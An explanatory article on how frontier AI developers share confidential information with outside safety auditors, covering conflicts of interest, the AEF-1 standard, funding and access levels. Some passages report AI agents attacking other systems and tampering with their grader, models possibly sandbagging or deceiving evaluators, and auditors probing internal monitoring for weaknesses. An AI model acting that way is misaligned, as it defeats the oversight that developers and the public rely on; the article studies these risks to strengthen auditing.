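# Confidentiality and information sharing between AI developers and outside safety auditors

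## What outside safety audits are and why they need confidential information

In an outside safety audit, an organisation independent of an AI developer examines the developer's models, records or safety claims. The audits that get the most attention are of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A safety claim is any statement a company makes about the risks a model poses, how well its safeguards work, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. The auditor checks the claim and reports to people who cannot check it themselves. Much of the evidence is secret, so any audit that is more than superficial depends on an agreement about what the auditor may see and what it may publish.

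### The parties and the evidence

The developer trains the model and holds nearly all the evidence about it. Outside auditors, whom many sources call evaluators or assessors, are mostly small nonprofits. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce among the few that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each originally an "AI Safety Institute". These state testers can draw on national-security expertise that private auditors usually lack. The public here includes business customers, insurers, investors, legislators and ordinary users. A model's release affects these people, but they see only what others choose to publish about it.

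Anyone can open an account and test a released model, but that leaves out much of what an auditor needs to see. Companies run some models only internally. They also keep versions without safeguards, which auditors need to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Training records show what went into a model and how much computing power the company used to train it. Incident logs record what has already gone wrong. Some of the most useful evidence is what staff remember. They may have ticked every box on a release checklist but remember that one test ran late and nobody read the results.

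In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect such non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers. They may also publish less about safeguards because criminals and hostile states read the same documents. Systems built from many interacting models will reveal less through their final answers, and more capable models may give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on tests.

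Publishing everything would cause serious problems, even though it is the obvious remedy. A full account of training methods would give trade secrets to competitors. A detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. Developers also withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon, because the analysis could help that person. Privacy law and export controls restrict some disclosures regardless of what the company would prefer.

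If a developer keeps everything private, the public has only the developer's word. Publishing longer documents does not solve this problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which describe its models and their dangers, run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the dilemma as a "transparency-security tradeoff".

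An audit is meant to soften the tradeoff by letting a few outsiders see the secret material under contract and publish their conclusions. The contract normally includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a binding promise not to share what one learns except as the agreement allows. Redaction means removing specific text, such as the name of an unreleased model, before a document is shared more widely. An approval right is much stronger because it lets the developer block all or part of a report. If the auditor marks the cuts, readers of a redacted report can tell that something is missing, but they may never learn that a blocked report existed.

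A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional tie that could bias the auditor's judgement or appear to. Money is the most familiar source, but access can also create a conflict, because an auditor that hopes to see a developer's next model before release has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

### Four kinds of audit work

Testing a model is the oldest and most common kind of outside safety audit. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year, describes the methods. Automated question sets test what a model knows about subjects such as dangerous biology. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools, often to solve a hacking puzzle by finding a hidden string of text. In red-teaming, domain experts try to get the model to give harmful help. Sometimes the testers also compare people who have the model's help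 with people who have only a search engine. The institute allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round and several weeks for the most intensive round.

Such tests need confidential access mainly because the auditor wants to test the model before its public release and with its safeguards turned off. The results apply more narrowly than they appear to. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The AI Security Institute likewise judged the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. The institute's paper is old by the standards of the field, but Mallen made his similar point in September 2026.

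A second kind of work examines the developer's written case rather than the model itself. This is either a risk report or a "safety case", which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how a reviewer traces each step from test result to conclusion and looks for common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. The reviewer needs the full document, including whatever the public version omits. A reviewer can still find the argument sound and be wrong about the company because, as the Forum concedes, documents describe a system as its designers intended it and may contain little about how it performs under stress.

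An incident investigation examines something that has already happened. In the most prominent case of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked other systems without being told to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to interfere with the system that was grading them. Investigators can learn what the agents did only from the logs, though testing a fresh copy of the model may show whether it would do the same again. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on what questions outside investigators of such behaviour should try to answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

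In an embedded assessment, outside staff work within the company and use some of its internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported the results of one in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic runs over its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A customer could not have found them, because customers have no access to that system. Embedded assessments also expose far more to the auditor than any question set does, including information unrelated to the audit.

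These kinds of work overlap in practice. An embedded auditor may run tests and read risk reports, and an incident investigation may need both.

### The argument for audits based on non-public information

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check on whether developers' claims about safety and security are true, and whether their systems and conduct meet applicable standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", and most of their argument depends on this access. Public material seldom shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether someone softened an unwelcome finding. The developer knows these things, but it is competing on speed and market position, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. An outsider with only public access has fewer reasons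 to distort the findings but too little information to check the claims. An audit therefore needs an independent expert to whom the developer gives confidential information.

Companies in other industries already open their financial records to auditors and their networks to penetration testers, who try to break in with permission to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues view these precedents critically. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of too much self-certification.

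They also argue that auditors need access to more than the single model under test. An audit can be correct about the model it tested but give a wrong picture of the company, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may confirm that a flagship chatbot is well protected, but the company may be running a riskier model internally, or may change the chatbot's filters a week after the test. The company may also poorly guard the storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a thief could steal them and run the model without any of the protections the auditor checked.

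No single audit can rule out all of this, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much the auditor verified directly and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor sees | What can still escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, formal statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
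| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper technical access, sample logs, full safety cases, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
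| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The important difference between the levels is whether the audit accounts for deliberate deception. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can catch errors and sloppiness but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deception, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither was feasible when they wrote. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates. Nobody has yet measured how often an audit at a given level misses what it should catch, so the levels are better treated as terms for describing audits than as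 a tested scale.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do much of the auditing. That does not make the argument wrong, and not every co-author endorses every claim. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' body, is more reserved. It says outside assessment can confirm internal work, test it by different methods or supply missing expertise, "where appropriate", and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and widen the scope as problems emerge. Both sides accept that outsiders should see some confidential material, but they disagree about who decides how much. This matters because an auditor can say little about material the developer did not think useful to share.

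### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team later became METR. Some people mistook this work and similar work on Anthropic's Claude for auditing, and METR issued a correction saying that it should not be considered to have "audited" either model. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations, all under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which improved on some of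 the earlier versions' limitations.

Government institutes came next. The UK institute started building its testing team in November 2023 and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the US institute signed agreements with the two companies in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

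Work on developers' written cases became visible in October 2025, when METR published two reviews within a week. One covered the method behind OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. The other covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. The review was unusual for its time. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, developers sometimes did not even name the evaluators they had used, and contract terms were rarely public. METR published reviews of further Anthropic risk reports in March and May 2026.

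On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. Anthropic committed to the first step of the plan without waiting for its competitors. This step would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the evaluators' tasks as verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the training process as well as the finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

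On paper, this is much more access than the GPT-4 pilots gave. A voluntary White House accord later that month encouraged other companies to take on outside auditors, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But a pledge of employee-like access does not by itself provide a high level of assurance. AAL-3 requires that someone other than the developer pay the auditor, and that the auditor be allowed to look into any area of concern. In October, CNBC listed funding, depth of access and reporting structure as unanswered questions, and OpenAI was still finalising its contracts.

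## Checking an auditor for conflicts of interest

Most readers of a confidential audit will never see the evidence behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust the auditors. A check for conflicts of interest should take place before anyone signs a contract, and it should cover the auditing organisation and each person who will do the work. It should look for ties to the developer's competitors as well as to the developer. If it finds one, the auditor can turn down the job, keep the affected person off it (recusal), or disclose the tie and let readers discount the findings.

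### The ties to look for

The first thing to check is how the auditor is paid. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. A fee that depends on a good result disqualifies an auditor, but a flat fee also creates pressure if the auditor needs next year's contract from the same company. According to the paper, research on financial auditing shows that such incentives push findings in management's favour. It is therefore more useful to know what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer than whether the auditor charged for one particular audit.

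Equity conflicts are harder to spot. Auditors hire from AI companies because the expertise is there, and those hires often cannot sell their shares until some time after leaving the company. Someone may therefore audit a former employer while much of their wealth still depends on its valuation. The problem grows when a company is about to go public, as Anthropic was in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

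An auditor's other business with a developer can matter more to it than the audit fee. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored problems rather than upset a valuable client. An AI auditor that also sells consulting to a developer, or sells products jointly with it, would have a similar amount to lose.

Evaluators who used to work for the developer may be judging work that they or their friends helped to produce. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to embarrass it. Family ties can also create a conflict, since shares owned by an evaluator's spouse belong to the same household. Some of a nonprofit auditor's donors may own part of an AI company.

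Ties to a competitor can bias an auditor against the developer it is auditing. An auditor partly owned by one developer might gain from a harsh report on another, and readers who look only for leniency would miss this bias.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt to turn these concerns into rules is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the forum, according to NPR. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist on which an evaluator records whether it met each condition.

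Three of its provisions deal with conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", meaning the developer under evaluation, has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Under 2.4, item 3 covers equity stakes, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and item 5 covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time.

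Only section 2.2 rules out any arrangements. An evaluator with a serious conflict can still satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it, so a completed checklist does not mean the evaluator has no conflicts. At best, it gives readers the facts they need to judge for themselves, and its value depends on whether it includes the right questions.

A few organisations already use the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists three examples: Transluce's evaluation of how models handle mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and the published principles of SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

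Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, is a worked example of requirement 2.3. Staff, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. At a minimum, Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer in question or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control.

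Transluce also publishes what share of its revenue comes from developers and their employees. In 2025 it received no revenue from developers themselves, but 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Few auditors publish figures this specific. However, the policy counts someone as a "developer employee" only if they worked for a developer when they donated, so the 32% would exclude a donor who left Anthropic last year and kept the shares.

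### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the most detailed public criticism of these arrangements. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman began in late November with the forum's members rather than its standard, mapping the connections between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for a large share of AI safety research. People also move within this network. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman made the map with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes, so its individual links need checking before anyone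 relies on them.

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1. In December he published a second essay, about the standard itself. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) starts with an invented case about two rag dolls, Andy and his sister Ann, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

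His choice of words matters because section 2.4 also contains the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator would surely read as covering Andy's job offer. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. The criticism is strongest where a truthful answer to a specific question leaves out something readers would want to know.

**Past work and job offers.** The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left OpenAI a month ago, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals normally set a look-back period. Bak-Coleman quotes the rule of *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, that competing interests are relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

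Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators who had previously worked for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its documentation for GPT-4o, a model he later helped Transluce evaluate. A 48-month rule would have covered both men. Neither example shows that anyone biased a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure rather than individual intentions.

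Bak-Coleman's example of a pending job is more complicated. It concerns METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. METR published a separate review that day of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Bak-Coleman says one of the assessment's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the entry for simultaneous employment was "No". But he links to the assessment's own transparency disclosures as his source, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though AEF-1's employment question did not require it to.

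METR's conflict-of-interest policy would explain the disclosure. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, the policy instructs staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is better than a list of yes-or-no questions, but METR applies it to itself. Disclosure also may not have been enough here, because the assessment relied on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A stricter rule would have required the evaluator to leave the project once the talks began. Cool-off periods apply similar reasoning to work that people take after an engagement ends.

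**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention the developer's competitors. OpenAI could in principle control an organisation that assesses Anthropic, and that organisation would only have to disclose any equity stake. Bak-Coleman compares this with the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules for panels that write their treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a panellist's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. The panellist may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

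The heart associations' rule suits AI audits better than journal rules do, because a guideline panel, like an audit team, makes a judgement that other people will act on. Journals mostly ask authors to disclose their interests once the research is finished. The forum's September letter is already stricter than AEF-1 on this point, since one of its conditions is that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Copying that wording into section 2.2 would make AEF-1 equally strict.

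In the rag-doll story, a sister owns the shares and a father's charity provides the funding. Transluce's minimum recusal rule covers spouses, partners and dependents, so it wouldn't cover a sister's shares, although staff would still have to report them if they amounted to a potential conflict. Extending automatic recusal to every relative and friend would be impractical in a field this small. It seems more workable to require staff to report close personal ties and let someone outside the project decide on recusal.

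Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He asks readers to imagine that investors in oil companies fund a charity, which funds a group that inspects those companies. Few people would call the inspectors independent just because the money passed through a charity.

A cruder version of this argument had already spread widely in September. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by Substack author Kevin Bass, who claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund charities that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. Some of the background is better supported. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At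 Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the charities Bass named, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

None of this shows that Anthropic shares paid for METR's work, let alone affected its findings. For a donor's stake to bias an audit, the donor would have to care about the stake, the charity would have to act on the donor's interest, and the evaluator would have to know and respond. Each step is possible, but this is a much weaker conflict than an evaluator personally holding shares. Bak-Coleman's stronger argument is that independence depends partly on what an outsider would reasonably believe. METR wrote its "reasonable person" test for staff working on an assessment,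 and he in effect asks why it should not apply to donors. A good answer would be to publish the large donors' names and any stakes they hold in AI developers, so that readers do not have to rely on viral posts for this information.

### Three cases

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The forum's letter, published shortly before, set a minimum condition that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. A joint business group would ordinarily count as such business.

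One argument for choosing Faculty is that its parent company, Accenture, is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small auditor that depends on fees may not be. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm, and it did not want to lose its lucrative consulting work. Even if Faculty's evaluators are entirely honest, they work for a parent company that sells services alongside the company they are evaluating. If Anthropic keeps the arrangement, it would help to publish how much the joint business is worth and who at Accenture can overrule Faculty.

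OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises the question of whether a competitor's investment in an auditor creates a conflict of interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its staff will use Goodfire's own platform to examine OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that basis. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

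An investment without control is a fairly modest conflict, and readers can allow for it once they know about it. Still, Goodfire's findings could damage OpenAI to an investor's benefit, or people could suspect this whenever the findings are bad. Goodfire would also need to keep OpenAI's secrets from Anthropic. A practical compromise, based on the cardiologists' rule, would be for Goodfire to supply the technical analysis and another assessor to draw the conclusions.

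Transluce, another of the four, also has a link to Anthropic and, like Goodfire, is now assessing OpenAI. Individual Anthropic employees donated nearly a third of its 2025 revenue. The donations gave Anthropic no stake in Transluce, but as a share of income they may well matter more to Transluce than one investor matters to Goodfire. Checking only who owns shares in an auditor would miss them.

In an older case, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was late to disclose that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024 but made the funding public only in December, when OpenAI announced a high score on it for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions,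 under a verbal agreement not to train on them. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted on the forum LessWrong that the late disclosure had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder.

Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI had funded and could see. Evaluators have also changed their practices since then. AEF-1 makes disclosing conflicts a condition of calling an evaluation independent, and Transluce promises to disclose any paid evaluation and to require the developer to do the same. But Epoch's difficulty began with a confidentiality clause, and an auditor that signs away the right to name its funder cannot keep a disclosure promise later. This is another reason to check for conflicts before agreeing on what to keep confidential.

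### Dependence on future access

Auditors usually have no right to see a developer's next model, so the hope of getting access can sway even an auditor with no financial or family ties to the developer. Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems AEF-1 cannot address. Disclosure does little to help, because nearly every auditor of non-public material would have to disclose the same conflict.

METR depends on developers for much of its work. By late September 2026, its website listed 22 risk assessments and model evaluations, 19 of them marked as partnerships with a developer. The other three, all evaluations of DeepSeek or Qwen models, had no company involvement. METR says it takes no compensation for risk assessments, but it accepts model access and free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer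 that cut METR off would disrupt much more than a single audit.

But METR has published unwelcome findings without losing its access. It reported on Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and between August and October Anthropic gave it what METR called unprecedented access to internal research data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system. Less than a month after METR announced that they had found several vulnerabilities, OpenAI signed METR as an embedded assessor. These cases are evidence that developers don't punish every criticism. They don't rule out that an evaluator has left out or softened something to stay on good terms with a developer. Developers may also be more tolerant of bugs they can fix than of a conclusion that they should not release a model.

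Longer agreements would reduce the pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on access, computing power and funding as well as on the evaluator's own conduct. Its conditions for joint testing programmes include multi-year access, with the duration and renewal terms in writing, and direct access for each participant rather than only through the lead organisation's platform. The paper applies these conditions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents and finds no public information on how long Kenya's access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

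OpenAI's first embedded assessments are much shorter than that. Apollo Research's team, for instance, will work inside the company for four months. If OpenAI alone decides whether to invite Apollo back, it will make that decision soon after Apollo reports. Written access rights can also protect an auditor during the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on them before the review begins, partly so that a developer is less likely to restrict access when an evaluator wants to follow up on a worrying result.

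### Who should pay

When the developer pays, as Anthropic is paying Accenture, funding is easy to obtain and the company creating the risk bears the cost of checking it. Funding can also grow with the number of models. The weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it next time. Fixed fees, long contracts and published terms would help, but the developer would still make that choice. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations on condition of disclosure, although Transluce had carried out none by November 2026.

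Philanthropy removes the direct link between an auditor's fees and its findings, and it can provide more money than the size of the field might suggest. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for more than a hundred AAL-1 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, though METR also has to fund its research. But donors can lose interest, and some have the stakes that Bak-Coleman objects to. Grants also don't guarantee money for permanent teams inside every large developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditing needs "a viable business model".

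A pooled fund would collect money from the whole industry, and someone other than the developer under audit would decide who gets it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) devotes a chapter to separating who pays from who evaluates, and treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as distinct problems. Selection is probably the hardest. If the developers control the fund's board, they could together favour lenient auditors. Auditors would then depend on a group of clients with a shared interest instead of a single client.

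Firms have set up their own inspectors before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects products ranging from cars to medical devices, and which Koivula and Tlaie see as a guide for AI. The insurance may have been as important as the shared ownership. An association that insures the boilers it inspects has a reason to inspect carefully, because it loses money when it misses a fault. None of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced gives an AI auditor a comparable incentive.

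Public money would free auditors from both clients and donors, and the government institutes in Britain and the United States are already publicly funded. That funding does not give them a right of access; their testing has relied on agreements with the developers. A state auditor also answers to politicians. CNBC reported that President Trump was unwilling to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. If the American institute found a serious problem in a leading model, it would be reporting that problem to his administration.

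Anthropic may soon provide a way to compare some of these funding models. Besides paying Accenture, it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, Tom's Guide reported. If paid and unpaid evaluators examined the same safeguards and both published their conclusions, readers could see whether the paid team was consistently more lenient. The comparison would work only if both teams had similar access, which Anthropic would grant.

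## Deciding what information and access the auditor receives

An auditor that has passed the conflict check still has to agree with the developer on what it will see. A practical way to decide is to start with the safety claim and identify the evidence that could prove it wrong. Asking for everything rarely works, because the company will refuse some of it and a small team could not read the rest.

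### Working back from a claim

The developer and the auditor should first write down precisely the claim being audited, including which models and dates it covers. The auditor can then list the ways the claim might be false and ask for the records or tests that would reveal each one.

In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research wants to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz lists the four claims the team will check: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

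The claim about internal use could be false because the company's monitoring missed an attempt, someone dismissed an alert, or a team ran a model without monitoring. A file of flagged incidents would help the auditor find only the dismissed alerts. To check the other two possibilities, the auditor needs a sample of unflagged logs and a list of every place where the company runs its models.

Other claims call for quite different evidence:

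| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs | What testing the public product would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give serious help with making a biological weapon | The model before release with its safeguards off; its written reasoning; permission to train it further; the company's own test results | Dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Training did not reward the model for deceiving its overseers | Training data, transcripts and rewards; copies of the model saved during training; records of attempted fixes | Bad incentives whose effects rarely appear in ordinary use |
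| Models have not tried to evade controls during internal use | Flagged and unflagged logs; a list of where models run; the monitoring system itself | All internal use |
| Staff followed the company's safety procedures before release | Dated test results and approvals; internal messages; private interviews | Late tests, ignored warnings and unrecorded exceptions |

A document written before the audit is usually better evidence than an answer prepared for the auditor, since its author had less reason to worry about how an outsider would read it. But auditors may need interviews to learn that such a document exists. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The documents included an unredacted draft critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing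 Team.

The weakness of starting from claims is that an auditor could check all the chosen claims thoroughly and still miss the company's biggest problem because none of them covered it. The agreement should therefore let the auditor ask for more information and access once the work has started.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels (ALs) to make the term more concrete. These levels describe only what a developer gives someone testing a model, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much a whole audit verified.

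| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Sending requests and reading answers before release, including from versions without safeguards; the model's raw written reasoning | Topics included in and excluded from training; the model's standing instructions; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
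| AL2, "grey-box" | Also training the model further on the auditor's own data; seeing the probability of each word; seeing how safety filters respond | Also the tools and settings of the released product; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also full access to the model's internal calculations and to the safety filters | Also a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employee access | More than 20 business days |

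Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. This is their own reading of the Code, which they admit is open to interpretation. The levels would be useful even if a regulator disagreed, because companies can say they "gave evaluators access" when describing very different amounts of access. For example, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations.

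Deeper access makes an auditor less likely to miss a danger. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An auditor who collects 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, the auditor can calculate the probability of that answer directly. Further training can bring out abilities that the model has but doesn't normally show. With AL3 access, the auditor may be able to tell from the model's internal calculations that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

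Wider access also reduces false alarms, in which an auditor overestimates the danger. An auditor with more time and information can repeat a surprising test, find out whether the company saw the same result, and check whether the released product has a safeguard against it. Developers therefore have their own reason to grant wider access, since an auditor with poor access may publish an alarming mistake.

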